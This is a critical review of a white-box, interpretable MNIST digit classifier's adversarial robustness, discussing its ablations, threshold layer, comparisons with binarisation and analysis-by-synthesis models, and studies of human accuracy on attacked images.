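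Satkiewicz also shows test images with the best-matching pose for each digit drawn on top. Three of these images are misclassified, and he says it is easy to see why in each case. The overlays have an advantage over a heatmap computed afterwards, because they show the quantity that the classifier uses. But only he has judged how readable they are, and a test with readers who had not built the model would be more convincing.

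### Training and results

Training ran for 15 epochs (passes through the training images) with noise augmentation. Each epoch took about nine seconds on a single CPU, for a total of a little over two minutes. Satkiewicz chose the settings by hand after a few rounds of experiments and reports that the results do not depend much on them.

He also adapted the design to all ten digits. That version has 50 stroke patterns of 14 by 14 pixels, each with a learned location, and replaces the two rules with a linear layer. The table gives approximate results for both versions.

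| Task | Parameters | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, L∞ 0.3 | Auto-PGD, L2 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 against 5 | 4,800 | 99.5% | 92% | 89% |
| All ten digits | 20,000 | 98% | 80% | not reported |

An early version of the paper, *A Conceptual Framework for White Box Neural Networks*, omitted clean accuracy because Satkiewicz considered it a poor guide to generalisation. Clean accuracy is still useful here because it shows that the two-digit model's robustness comes with very little loss of accuracy on ordinary images.

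The 92% is not comparable with published results for full MNIST, because with two classes guessing is right half the time and an attacker has only one wrong answer to aim for instead of nine. Satkiewicz's results were 92% on the pair and 80% on all ten digits, so the pair seems easier, although the two models are not identical. He suggests, however, that the pair might be harder than the whole dataset.

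The ten-digit result, which is the one to compare with other work, is about nine points below that of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network at the same budget. That is still a good result for a network with 20,000 parameters trained without attacks, and it suggests that robustness on MNIST does not always require a large model. However, the ten-digit version is harder to interpret because its last layer has 500 weights instead of two short rules, and a person has to look at 50 patterns to follow a decision.

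The paper's "human-level" wording depends on letting the model set aside the fifth of attacked images on which it is least confident.

### Which parts make it robust

Satkiewicz removed or simplified parts of the two-digit model to see how much each contributes. The table shows his results, converted to approximate accuracy under attack at an L∞ budget of 0.3.

| Version of the model | Robust accuracy |
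|---|---|
| Complete | 92% |
| Two stroke patterns instead of eight | 90% |
| No kernels | 86% |
| No noise during training | 30% |
| No thresholds and no kernels | 0% |

The last row is the most relevant to whether readable models are robust. Without its first two layers, the model has only its most readable parts, the stroke patterns and the rules, and an attacker can fool it on every image. Satkiewicz calls the stroke layer the main reason for the model's interpretability, but says attacks easily fool it when it works directly on the input. Adding the thresholds raises robust accuracy from zero to about 86%.

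A simplified example shows why the strokes alone fail. Suppose 40 pixels belong only to the pattern for 3 and another 40 only to the pattern for 5, all with equal weight. A slightly sloppy 3 covers 24 of the first group and 8 of the second, which gives the 3 a lead of 16. The attacker darkens the 24 inked pixels in the first group by 0.3 and brightens the 32 blank pixels in the second group by 0.3. The lead falls by 0.3 × 56 = 16.8, and the answer changes to 5. Every pixel still looks clearly dark or clearly light, but the 56 small changes add up to the equivalent of almost 17 pixels of new or missing ink. If the classifier first sets each pixel to either on or off, the changes have no effect and the lead stays at 16.

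Satkiewicz gives essentially this diagnosis. He looked at which poses had wrongly matched the attacked images and traced the failures to the large budget combined with a layer that responds linearly over wide ranges. He then added the thresholds and kernels to fix them. This is probably the paper's best argument for interpretability, since it is hard to imagine debugging an ordinary deep network this way.

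It also means that attacks influenced the design. The model still counts as trained without adversarial training, but its author knew the attack and its budget when he designed the layers that stop it. He says he designed the model primarily to withstand L∞ attacks, so its results in that norm are less surprising than they would be for a model designed only to be readable.

Reducing the stroke patterns from eight to two lowers accuracy by only about two points. The smaller model has one pattern for 3 and one for 5, so its rules don't need an "any of these" part, and it has only about 1,250 parameters. Satkiewicz also found that an ordinary linear layer can replace the rules if it starts from suitable weights; otherwise, some of the model's few units may stop responding to any input. He concludes that the rule layer may be too general for MNIST. The logical part of the framework therefore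 contributes little to robustness on this task, although it makes the final decision easier to state in words.

### Why the thresholds work at 0.3

The learned thresholds fit MNIST and its customary budget of 0.3 very well. At that budget, a black pixel can rise only to 0.3, below the 0.365 threshold, and stays off, while a white pixel can fall only to 0.7, above the 0.556 threshold, and stays on. At a budget of 0.4, a black pixel can reach 0.4 and become undecided. A white pixel that falls to 0.6 stays on, because it changes state only once the budget exceeds 0.444.

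The steps are smooth, so "stays off" is an approximation. The table shows an estimate of how good the approximation is, based on Satkiewicz's code for the threshold layer. The estimate uses the learned thresholds and the initial values of the layer's other settings, which training may have changed. The middle column shows the same pixel on a linear scale from −1 to 1 for comparison.

| Pixel value | Straight scale | Output of the threshold layer |
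|---|---|---|
| 0 (black) | −1.00 | −0.97 |
| 0.3 | −0.40 | −0.81 |
| 0.4 | −0.20 | −0.22 |
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 1 (white) | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Raising a black pixel by 0.3 moves the output by 0.17, compared with 0.60 on the straight scale, so the layer removes nearly three quarters of the change. Raising it by 0.4 moves the output by about 0.75, compared with 0.80, so the layer gives almost no protection. Most of an MNIST image is black background, so robust accuracy should drop sharply somewhere between budgets of 0.3 and 0.4. Plotting accuracy against budget would test this, but the paper reports accuracy only at 0.3.

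The thresholds don't give perfect accuracy even at 0.3 because the edges of pen strokes contain grey pixels. An attacker can move any pixel between 0.256 and 0.665 into whichever of the three states is most harmful. The kernels probably help by taking the surrounding pixels into account, which would fit the six points they add.

The pixel argument does not obviously explain why the noise accounts for about 62 points. Satkiewicz says only that the model needs to see variations in pixel intensity during training. The noise probably moves the thresholds to the right place. They started at 0.25 and 0.75, so a change of 0.3 could push a black pixel over the lower threshold and a white pixel under the upper one. Clean MNIST pixels are nearly all close to 0 or 1, so moving the thresholds would barely affect the loss on clean images, and training without noise would hardly move them.

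The training noise has a mean of 0.05. If its spread of 0.25 is a standard deviation, it pushes about 21% of black pixels above a threshold of 0.25 but only 10% above 0.365, and about 12% of white pixels below a threshold of 0.75 but only 2% below 0.556. Moving both thresholds towards the middle therefore makes the pixels easier to read under random noise, and it also happens to stop the attacker from pushing pixels across the thresholds. Fixing the thresholds at their learned values and training without noise would test this explanation. If robust accuracy stayed near 30%, the noise must also be improving the kernels or the stroke patterns.

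### The binarisation baseline

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) had already shown, in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, that thresholding alone can make a classifier considerably more robust on this dataset. MNIST pixels are almost binary, so a model that rounds each pixel to 0 or 1 ignores most changes smaller than 0.5. They tested this by rounding the input of an ordinary convolutional network, and also introduced a robust model of their own. The table gives accuracy on all ten digits after the best of many attacks on each image. The L0 budget is 12 pixels.

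| Model | Clean | L∞ 0.3 | L2 1.5 | L0 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 0% | 8% | 19% |
| The same type of network with rounded input | 98.5% | 64% | 3% | 38% |
| Mądry and colleagues' network | 98.8% | 88% | 35% | 0% |

Rounding raises L∞ accuracy from 0% to 64% without adversarial training or making the network any more readable. The median size of the smallest successful L∞ change is 0.34 for both the rounded network and the adversarially trained one. Schott and colleagues conclude that simple rounding can achieve much of the L∞ robustness that adversarial training gives on MNIST. They also warn that accuracy at one budget can mislead, because Mądry and colleagues optimised their network for a budget of exactly 0.3. The same warning applies to thresholds that a change of 0.3 is just too small to cross.

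This makes it hard to draw any general conclusion from Satkiewicz's L∞ results. The 16-point gap between his ten-digit model and the rounded network might come from the strokes and kernels, the noise training, the use of two learned thresholds instead of one fixed at 0.5, or differences in the attacks. The natural control would be an ordinary network behind his threshold layer, trained with the same noise and tested with the same attacks. If it also reached about 80%, the readable parts would not explain the robustness.

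The L2 result is a partial reply. Thresholds help much less in this norm because an attacker can concentrate the whole budget on a few pixels and push each one just past a threshold. With a budget of 1.5, the squared pixel changes can add up to 2.25. In a network without thresholds, that is enough to turn two pixels from black to white. With rounding at 0.5, it is enough for about nine, because each needs a change of only 0.5, which adds 0.25 to the total. This may be why the rounded network does slightly worse than the ordinary one in the L2 column. In Satkiewicz's model, turning a black pixel fully on takes a change of 0.556, so the same budget is enough for seven pixels, yet the two-digit model keeps about 89% accuracy. If that figure is right, the later layers must also add robustness. A few altered pixels have little effect on a match that adds up a whole stroke, and the kernel layer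 may suppress isolated bright pixels before they reach it.

But the 89% comes from a single gradient-based attack, Auto-PGD, and such results can be misleading. Schott and colleagues found that Mądry and colleagues' network kept 88% accuracy at the same L2 budget under an iterative gradient attack, but only 37% under the Boundary Attack, which uses no gradients. The white-box model might not drop as much, particularly since it has only two classes. Still, because the model has steep thresholds, it is especially important to test it with a gradient-free attack as well.

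### Which checks exist

The evidence for the L∞ figure is better. Satkiewicz ran AutoAttack, which normally includes the gradient-free Square Attack, and found almost the same accuracy as with 40-step PGD. This is evidence against severe gradient masking. The smooth steps also help the attacker because their slope is never zero, even on the flat parts. The slope there is small, but this does not slow down an L∞ attack, which uses only the sign of the gradient.

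The 92% may not be exactly comparable with leaderboard results, because Satkiewicz may have used a different implementation of AutoAttack. The DLR part of AutoAttack cannot run unchanged on two classes, and the settings he lists include a step size of 0.1, which Auto-PGD normally sets automatically.

He also ran the Boundary Attack on sample images to find the smallest changes that change the classifier's answer. He shows these changes as pictures and says people can easily spot and understand them. Reporting their L2 lengths for the whole test set would have been more useful, because the 89% figure lacks a gradient-free check.

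The paper does not report an adaptive attack. A good one would compute gradients with gentler slopes for the thresholds and the kernel layer, which replaces negative responses with zero and so may leave dark background pixels with no gradient. It would also target each pose of each wrong stroke in turn, because the stroke layer passes on only the best of 32 poses. This would take little computing power on a model of this size. The paper also does not report how much its figures vary between training runs, or any L0 results. L0 results would be interesting because thresholds offer no protection against an attacker who can change a pixel completely. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network, for example, fell to zero when an attacker could change up to 12 pixels.

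314 Foundation, which Satkiewicz lists as his affiliation, has published the code as Jupyter notebooks, which combine code with its output, so anyone can repeat the training in minutes. But nobody seems to have published an independent replication or an attempt to break the model, so the 92% is one author's measurement of his own design. Re-testing may well lower it, though the small gap between the PGD and AutoAttack results makes it unlikely that accuracy will collapse completely at 0.3.

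### Beyond MNIST

Satkiewicz has been optimistic about extending the classifier to harder datasets such as CIFAR-10. In the early version of the paper, he mentions encouraging preliminary experiments on more complex data and expects the extension to be "relatively straightforward", with some engineering. He is more careful in the later version, where he says that future work would need more complex datasets and more nuanced semantic features, and lists finding a suitable way to represent colour among the open problems. He also suggests adding layers that slide the stroke patterns across an image, so that a model could recognise off-centre objects and then combine them into scenes.

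The thresholds work mainly because MNIST pixels leave a wide gap between black and white in which to place them, but the pixels of a colour photograph take values across the whole range. If those values were spread evenly, about 6% of the pixels would lie within 8/255 of any given threshold, and an attacker could push all of them across it. Reducing a photograph to two or three brightness levels would also remove much of the information needed to recognise what it shows. The stroke layer might carry over to photographs in some form, but it had no robustness of its own even on digits. A version for CIFAR-10 would need a different first layer, one that discards the differences in colour and brightness that do not matter in photographs, and nobody has yet shown what that layer would be.

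*Tapping into the Black Box* (Satkiewicz, 2025) modifies how gradients pass backwards through large networks already trained on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs, so that the gradients show recognisable features of each class. Because the method explains existing black-box networks instead of building readable ones, it does not test whether the 2024 design works on photographs.

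## Comparison with human performance

When allowed to decline to answer, the white-box digit classifier reaches 98% precision at 80% recall on attacked images of 3s and 5s. Satkiewicz calls this precision human-level, but he reports no experiment with people and cites no source for human accuracy. He also described the accuracy under attack as human-level in the paper's early abstract, then changed this to "almost human-level" in the later one.

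### What 98% precision means

The classifier attaches a confidence to every answer. A user can therefore set a threshold, accept the answers above it and ask a person to look at the remaining images. A "positive" usually means a member of some class, such as an image that shows a 3. Here it means an image that the model classifies correctly, so the definitions are:

precision = correct answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

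recall = correct answers accepted ÷ all correct answers.

If the user accepts every answer, recall is 100% and precision equals robust accuracy, which is about 92%. Raising the confidence threshold lowers recall because some correct answers are rejected, but it raises precision as long as the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong.

If an attacker has altered 100 images and the model is right on 92 of them, then at 80% recall the user accepts 0.8 × 92 = 73.6 correct answers. At 98% precision, accepted answers total 73.6 ÷ 0.98 = 75.1, which leaves 24.9 images for a person.

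| Out of 100 attacked images | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 73.6 | 1.5 | 75.1 |
| Passed to a person | 18.4 | 6.5 | 24.9 |
| Total | 92 | 8 | 100 |

About 25% of attacked images would need a person, not about 20% as Satkiewicz says. The 20% figure is the share of correct answers that the model gives up.

Abstaining still works well. It filters out about four fifths of the model's mistakes, and the error rate is 2% among accepted answers compared with 26% among the rest. Satkiewicz computed the curve with 40-step PGD, a reasonable attack for this purpose because it raises the loss, and with two classes a higher loss means more confidence in the wrong answer. An attack that stops as soon as the answer changes would have produced mostly low-confidence mistakes, which are easy to filter out. However, he read the 98% accuracy on accepted answers off a curve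 for the test images themselves. A real user would have to fix the confidence threshold in advance, and a stronger attack might produce more mistakes above it.

The paper also describes the "entire system", meaning the model plus the person, as having human-level reliability. Coming close to human reliability is not very surprising when a human supplies a quarter of the answers. The system gets 98.5 out of 100 images right if the person makes no mistakes on their 25, and about 96 if the person gets 90% of them right. The result therefore depends on how well people classify the images that the model found hardest, which nobody has measured.

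The 92% the model achieves when it has to answer every time is the fairer measure of its performance on its own. Whether that is close to human level depends on how well people do on the same images.

### People looking at attacked digits

*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) reports an experiment in which 349 Mechanical Turk workers each looked at three MNIST digits, original or attacked. Of these workers, 74 saw only unaltered digits, from a set of 222. When the attack changed less than 14.29% of the pixels (112 of 784), people recognised the images as digits 95% of the time and named the right digit 90% of the time. Both figures were only slightly lower than for unaltered digits.

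The attack therefore had little effect on these people, even though 112 pixels is more than nine times the L0 budget at which Mądry and colleagues' network lost all its accuracy. But 90% accuracy is surprisingly low for reading digits, since the 10% error rate is five times the 2% that Satkiewicz treats as human-level. Some of the gap may come from the task, because these people chose among ten digits instead of two, and some probably comes from paid workers hurrying through small, blocky images. A careful reader would presumably do much better. "Human-level" is thus a vague standard without specifying which people, how motivated they are and what they are choosing between.

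Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people can guess how a network will misclassify an image. In one of their eight experiments, 200 people saw 100 attacked MNIST digits, each of which had changed a network's classification. They guessed the new classification from the nine digits other than the original, so chance was one in nine. Agreement with the network was above chance for 89% of participants and 73% of images.

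These percentages are the shares of people and images that beat chance, not the share of correct guesses, so someone who guessed right 20% of the time could count towards the 89%. The participants also knew that the obvious answer was unavailable. The experiment shows that the altered pixels often contain a visible hint of the wrong digit, but not that they would fool people. Zhou and Firestone also note that this attack altered up to 14% of the pixels and often covered important parts of the digit.

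Their other experiments used stranger images, including abstract patterns that a network labels as familiar objects. In one test, 200 people viewed 48 such patterns and chose between the network's label and a random one. They picked the network's label 74% of the time, and agreement was above chance on 94% of the images. When the alternative was the network's second choice, such as "pretzel" for an image it labeled "bagel", 91% of people still tended to prefer its first choice, but agreement was above chance on only 71% of the images.

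*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* disputes the broader conclusion that people and networks see such images alike. It describes the agreement as weak and highly variable, and attributes it to educated guesses based on superficial features, such as colour, and on the short list of possible answers. In five further experiments, the researchers varied the choice of images, the possible answers, the attack and the network's training data. Agreement dropped to near chance once they controlled for these factors, which seriously weakens claims about vision in general. Colour cannot explain the MNIST result, because the digits are grey, but the limited choice of answers and the choice of attack could.

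### Images on which models disagree

The most informative human study for digit classifiers is *Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2019). It uses images generated without starting from a test image, on which two models give confident but incompatible answers. At least one model must be wrong about each image, and people can judge which.

To make an image that model A sees as a 7 and model B sees as a 3, the method starts from random noise and increases this score:

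min { A(7), 1 − A(3), B(3), 1 − B(7) },

where A(7) is the probability that model A gives to the presence of a 7. The score is high only if all four terms are high. For example, if A gives 0.9 to 7 and 0.1 to 3, while B gives 0.8 to 3 and 0.05 to 7, the terms are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, and the score is 0.8. Golan and colleagues treated 0.75 as sufficiently controversial.

Golan and colleagues compared nine MNIST models, which gives 36 pairs, and selected 20 images per pair. Thirty people saw these 720 images and 100 ordinary test digits in random order. They rated how likely each of the ten digits was to be present in each image, from 0% to 100%. The ratings did not have to add up to 100%, so a person could report two digits in an image or none. The researchers then calculated the correlation between each person's ratings and each model's probabilities. For comparison, they also calculated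 how well the average of the other people's ratings predicted each person's.

All nine models predicted people's ratings significantly less well than other people did. The best was Schott and colleagues' robust model, which learns a separate model of each digit's appearance and chooses the digit whose model best explains the image. Next came a simple method that compares an image with all the training examples of each class, then a network that classifies by how well it can reconstruct the image, and then a network adversarially trained in the L2 norm. The rest did significantly worse, including Mądry and colleagues' L∞ network, despite its high robust accuracy. When two ordinary networks disagreed about an image, people usually didn't see a digit in it.

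A model can give stable answers near every test image and still classify noise as digits, which weakens the link between robust accuracy and human-like perception. The models' ranking also depended on the images, and no model was best on all of them. On ordinary test digits alone, the two models that describe what each digit looks like predicted human responses less well than the ordinary networks did.

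Golan and colleagues did not test Satkiewicz's classifier, which came later. It might do poorly on this kind of test, because a single curved fragment could satisfy its rule for a 3, although a person would probably say the image contains no digit. The two-digit model also cannot output "neither". However, its stroke patterns resemble parts of real digits, so the images that activate it most strongly may look more like digits than those for an ordinary network.

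A second experiment with 60 people and seven CIFAR-10 models gave a somewhat different ranking. The best model was trained both to classify images and to learn which images are likely, and two adversarially trained networks came next. The method that compares an image with all the training examples, which had come second on MNIST, came last. A model that agrees with people about digits may therefore agree with them much less about photographs.

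### Attacked photographs

Bartoldson and colleagues came closest to measuring human robust accuracy on a standard benchmark. Their best CIFAR-10 network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack. Three members of the team classified these attacked images and rated their confidence in each answer as low or high. GPT-4 did the same task.

The three people did not look at the other 7,371 images, which the network had classified correctly, but Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would get all of them right. On that assumption, average human accuracy on the whole attacked test set is 90.46%, which implies that the three people were right on about 64% of the images they saw. GPT-4 was right on 44% of those images, which gives 85.31% on the whole set under the same assumption.

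People also misclassify some unaltered CIFAR-10 images, so the three people classified the original versions as well. Their accuracy on the attacked images was on average 25% lower than on the originals, and at least 21% lower for each person. They saw the originals second, so memory may have raised those scores a little, but it probably does not explain such a large difference.

Bartoldson and colleagues attribute the difference to attacked images that no longer show their original class. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four participants labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. For 39% of the invalid images, most participants made the same mistake as the network, often because the attack had created a recognisable object of the wrong class. The others were mostly too ambiguous to classify.

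Removing the invalid images raises the network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate from 90.46% to 96.46%. The higher human figure is partly circular, because the same people's answers decided which images to remove. An image that everyone misread because it was small and blurry would count as invalid even if the attack had not changed its class. A second group of viewers should have supplied the human score. The study also had few participants, who knew what the research was about. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge the small sample and have put some of the images in an online quiz to collect more data.

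Even so, the result casts doubt on 100% accuracy as the right target for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The best network was about 17 points below the human estimate and 26 points below 100%. The human estimate is also close to the roughly 90% at which Bartoldson and colleagues expect adversarial training to stop improving. They estimate that reaching that level by scale alone would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations.

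The same allowance would probably make little difference to Satkiewicz's result. Ink and background stay distinguishable on MNIST at an L∞ budget of 0.3, so an attack should rarely make a 3 look like a 5 to a person. If so, people should be about as accurate on his attacked images as on clean ones, and the model's 92% would be clearly lower. This is an inference from the pixel values, though, and a few carelessly written digits may look enough like another digit to be exceptions.

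### Why the comparison is uneven

All these experiments give people an advantage, because the attacks are designed to fool a model rather than a person. PGD cannot target a person, because nobody can compute a brain's gradient. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) adds that human answers vary from one viewing to the next and depend on what the person saw before, so the usual search methods don't apply. Bartoldson and colleagues say that their human figures do not show how people would perform under a direct attack. A human score on images made against a network is like a model's score under a single transferred attack, so it is an optimistic estimate of human robustness.

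It is unclear how optimistic this estimate of human robustness is. The 2023 paper sets a demanding standard for a convincing adversarial example for people. A small change to an arbitrary picture, such as one of bananas, must make a person see a class chosen in advance, such as a crocodile. None of the experiments above comes close to meeting this standard. But failing to find such changes without access to the brain is weak evidence that they don't exist.

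Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tried to work around the lack of a usable gradient for human vision. They computed changes that fooled ten networks at once, expecting these to be more likely to fool an unknown system too. In front of each network they put a layer that blurs the image towards its edges, as the human eye does. The attack could change each pixel by up to 32 on a scale of 0 to 255, or about 0.125 on a scale of 0 to 1. People can notice changes of that size, but with unlimited time they would still see the original class.

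In the experiment, 38 people chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. Each image appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by ten high-contrast random patterns that interrupted further processing. The short display caused people to make some mistakes even on clean images, so small effects could be measured. It also left little time for the brain's feedback connections to act, which the networks lacked.

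Some images carried the same change flipped upside down, which should have done about as much harm if the change had merely made images harder to see. In another condition, neither answer was correct. People might see an aeroplane altered so that the networks would classify it as a dog, and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". Any shift towards "dog" would come from the content of the change. Elsayed and colleagues concluded that changes that transfer strongly between networks also influence people who see the images briefly.

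The comparison with people depends on viewing time and on the network used to make the images. Bartoldson and colleagues note that images made against ordinary networks have fooled people only under time pressure. They also cite 2023 work by Gaziv and colleagues in which images made against robust networks misled people more easily, and extra time did not always help. To fool a robust model, an attacker has to make meaningful changes to the image, which are more likely to affect people's judgments too. If the changes that fool Satkiewicz's digit classifier are as readable as he believes, people might score worse on images made against it than on images made against an ordinary network, and the classifier would then look closer to human level without being any better.

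A further problem is how to define the correct answer. Elsayed and colleagues keep the label that people gave to the clean image and assume that a small change cannot alter the true class. They point out that if a mistake meant any departure from human judgement, people could never be fooled. But keeping the old label can misjudge a model. Golan and colleagues describe "invariance attacks", in which a person edits an image within the permitted budget until it shows another class. The old label then counts a model as robust if it wrongly keeps its original answer and as fooled if it correctly changes it.

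### A fair test

A fair test of the digit classifier would show people and the model the same attacked images of 3s and 5s, with an L∞ budget of 0.3, and preferably a second set with an L2 budget of 1.5. It would mix in clean versions so participants could not assume every image was altered, and no participant would see both versions of the same image. No participant should have helped build the model. Golan and colleagues checked for careless participants by timing answers and repeating some images at the end, and the same checks would work here.

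The test needs many images because the differences are small. On 200 images, a score of 98% has a standard error of one percentage point, so the test could not reliably separate 98% from 99%. With all roughly 1,900 test images of 3s and 5s, the standard error falls to about 0.3 points. Each person could judge part of the set.

People should also be allowed to abstain, as the model is. They would give a confidence with every answer, and the evaluator would plot accuracy on accepted answers against the share of images accepted, for both people and the model. That share is a better basis for comparison than recall, because 80% recall means a different number of images for a person who gets 99% right than for a model that gets 92% right. At the operating point Satkiewicz chose, the model answers about 75% of the images. A person who may skip the hardest quarter of the digits might make almost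 no mistakes on the rest. In Bartoldson and colleagues' study, people who reported high confidence were usually right, so human confidence should be useful for deciding which answers to accept.

Several people should judge each image, because one misreading among ten viewers is probably a slip, while eight of ten calling an attacked 3 a 5 probably means the image has changed class. One group would decide which images are still valid and another would provide the human score, which avoids the circularity in the CIFAR-10 study. The results should include scores with and without the invalid images. The instructions also need care. In pilot runs for the CIFAR-10 experiment, Golan and colleagues found that some people reported seeing nothing in any unnatural image, so they asked participants to report even a hint of an object and offered a bonus for detecting difficult ones.

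The comparison should use images from direct attacks on the white-box model and from attacks on other networks, both ordinary and adversarially trained. Images made to attack another network give the most even comparison available, because they target neither the people nor the white-box model. Direct attacks show how much accuracy the white-box model loses when the attacker knows the model, a loss that nobody can measure in the same way for people.

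An evaluator could narrow that gap by giving the attacker several tries at each person. For example, people could see ten attacked versions of the same digit, each made against a different network, and the digit would count as robust only if they got all ten right. A person who errs at random on 1% of views would fail at least once on 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%, of the digits even without an attack, so the test would need a control group that judges ten clean or randomly altered copies of each digit. The effect of the attacks would be the difference between the groups' failure rates. Viewing time should be unlimited in the main test, because the model can use all the information in the image. A separate run with brief displays would show how much people depend on the extra time.

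## Attack experiments on other interpretable designs

Satkiewicz's digit classifier is a single design, so its results can't show whether interpretable models in general withstand attacks better than black boxes. In a good test, researchers would train an interpretable model and a black box of similar size on the same data, then attack both with equal strength. Few experiments do all of this. The interpretable models tested also vary in how much of their computation a person can read, from classifiers that compare an image with visible examples to deep networks with one readable layer.

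### Analysis by synthesis

The MNIST model that best predicted people's ratings in Golan and colleagues' experiment classifies a digit by redrawing it. Schott and colleagues, who built it, call the method analysis by synthesis (ABS). Each of the ten classes has its own network, trained to draw digits of that class from a short list of numbers called a code. To classify an image, the model searches for the code that best reproduces the image in each network, then picks the class with the highest score.

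If G_c(z) is the picture that the network for class c draws from the code z, the score of class c for an image x is

score_c(x) = max over z of [ −‖G_c(z) − x‖² / (2σ²) − penalty(z) ].

The norm is L2 and σ is a constant. The penalty discourages unusual codes, from which the network for 3s might generate an image that isn't a 3. During training, a second network estimates the code from the image. An attacker could fool that network, so a search replaces it at test time. The search tries 8,000 random codes for each class and refines the best one in 50 gradient steps. A person can look at the ten reproductions and see why the model chose one class, although the networks that generate them are black boxes.

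The score changes only gradually with the image. Suppose the best reproduction as a 3 is at an L2 distance of 4 from the image, and the best as a 5 is at 6. A change of length ε can move the image at most ε farther from that 3 and at most ε closer to any 5 the model can generate. Without the penalties, the predicted digit stays the same until ε reaches 1, half the gap. With the penalties included, Schott and colleagues calculated a lower bound on the smallest successful change that averages 0.69 over the test images. The bound isn't strictly proven, because it assumes the search always finds the best code.

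The search also makes it hard to compute gradients in the usual way, which could hide adversarial examples from standard attacks. Schott and colleagues therefore estimated gradients by altering pixels slightly and recording how the scores changed. They also ran attacks that need no gradients, and wrote one for this design, Latent Descent. It finds the highest-scoring wrong class, moves the image 1% of the way towards that class's reproduction, and repeats until the answer changes. It then shrinks the change as far as it can.

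The table gives accuracy on all ten digits after the most effective attack on each image. Binary ABS is a version of ABS that first rounds every pixel to 0 or 1. The nearest-neighbour classifier gives an image the class of the most similar training image.

| Model | Clean | L2 1.5 | L∞ 0.3 | L0 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABS | 99.0% | 80% | 8% | 78% |
| Binary ABS | 99.0% | 39% | 77% | 82% |
| Nearest neighbour | 96.9% | 53% | 22% | 34% |
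| Mądry and colleagues' network | 98.8% | 35% | 88% | 0% |

Schott and colleagues claim state-of-the-art robustness in all three norms, but they need two models to achieve it. ABS does well in L2 but nearly fails in L∞. This is expected because changing every pixel by 0.3 gives an L2 length of 8.4, more than five times the L2 budget. Binary ABS adds rounding, which fixes the L∞ result but halves the L2 result. Binary ABS would have beaten Mądry and colleagues' network, which was trained for exactly 0.3, if the L∞ budget had been 0.35 instead of 0.3.

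Latent Descent was weaker than some general attacks. On its own it left ABS with 85% accuracy in L2, while the Boundary Attack left 83%. It left Binary ABS with 97%, while DeepFool with estimated gradients left 41%. A better adaptive attack is possible because an attacker doesn't need to estimate the gradient. Once the search has found the best code z, the gradient of a class's score is (G_c(z) − x)/σ². To close the gap between the true class and a wrong one, the attacker should move the image x in the direction of the wrong class's reproduction minus the true class's, and then search for new codes. When the true class's reproduction is already close to the image, this direction is almost the same as Latent Descent's, so the 80% might not fall by much. The figures for Binary ABS are less certain.

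### Generative classifiers on harder images

Photographs are much harder to reconstruct than digits. In a preliminary test, ABS reached only 54% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, had the same problem with related models, which exceeded 98% clean accuracy on MNIST, while two fully generative versions stayed below 50% on CIFAR-10. They therefore used a two-class task, aeroplanes against frogs, on which the generative models exceeded 90%. They attacked the 1,577 test images that every model had classified correctly and found the generative models more robust than comparable networks that predict the class directly. The attacks came from a standard software library, so the result shows resistance to common attacks rather than to adaptive ones.

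A compromise is to put a generative classifier on top of a conventional image network's features. *A Robust Adversarial Ensemble with Causal (Feature Interaction) Interpretations for Image Classification* (Zhao, Pisu and colleagues, 2024) does this with VGG, training only on clean images. Under a 30-step L2 PGD attack on CIFAR-10, the combined model kept more than 80% accuracy at a budget of 0.05 and about 50% at 0.1. VGG alone fell below 20% before the budget reached 0.05.

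These budgets are surprisingly small and may use another scale. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so an L2 change of 0.1 spread evenly over them alters each by 0.0018, less than half of one brightness level on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Even an undefended network would probably not collapse at half that budget. Zhao and colleagues used only FGSM and PGD, which gives weak evidence of robustness for a model that draws random samples each time it classifies an image. They also report that their model is more interpretable, but one of their measures of interpretability is how large an adversarial change has to be to succeed, so a link between that measure and robustness is partly circular.

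### Prototype classifiers

Learning vector quantisation (LVQ) is an older and more readable design. It learns a few prototypes for each class, which for MNIST are pictures of typical digits, and gives an input the class of the nearest one. In the generalised version, GLVQ, training lowers the average of

(d⁺ − d⁻) / (d⁺ + d⁻),

where d⁺ is the squared distance to the nearest prototype of the true class and d⁻ is the squared distance to the nearest prototype of any other class. The value is negative when the classifier is right and approaches −1 as the wrong prototypes get relatively further away. Training therefore pushes the classes apart in pixel space without running an attack.

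*Robustness of Generalized Learning Vector Quantization Models against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) compares GLVQ with two variants that measure distance differently. The tangent-distance variant, GTLVQ, gives each prototype w a set of learned directions, which are the columns of a matrix W. It measures the distance from the image to the nearest picture that these directions can produce:

d(x) = min over θ of ‖x − (w + Wθ)‖.

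One direction might make a 7 lean, for example, so a leaning 7 is still close to the prototype. These variations resemble the poses in Satkiewicz's semantic features, except that they form a continuous range and are learned during training. The matrix variant, GMLVQ, instead applies a learned linear map to the difference between image and prototype, then measures the length of the result.

GLVQ and GTLVQ were highly robust, while GMLVQ was susceptible to attack. The paper attributes the good results to maximising the margin between classes "in an appropriate space". In GLVQ and GTLVQ, a pixel change of length ε changes the unsquared distance to a prototype by at most ε. The map in GMLVQ can stretch some directions. If it stretches one tenfold, a change of 0.1 in that direction in the image becomes a change of 1 in the space where the classifier measures distance, so a wide margin there may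 correspond to a very narrow one in pixels.

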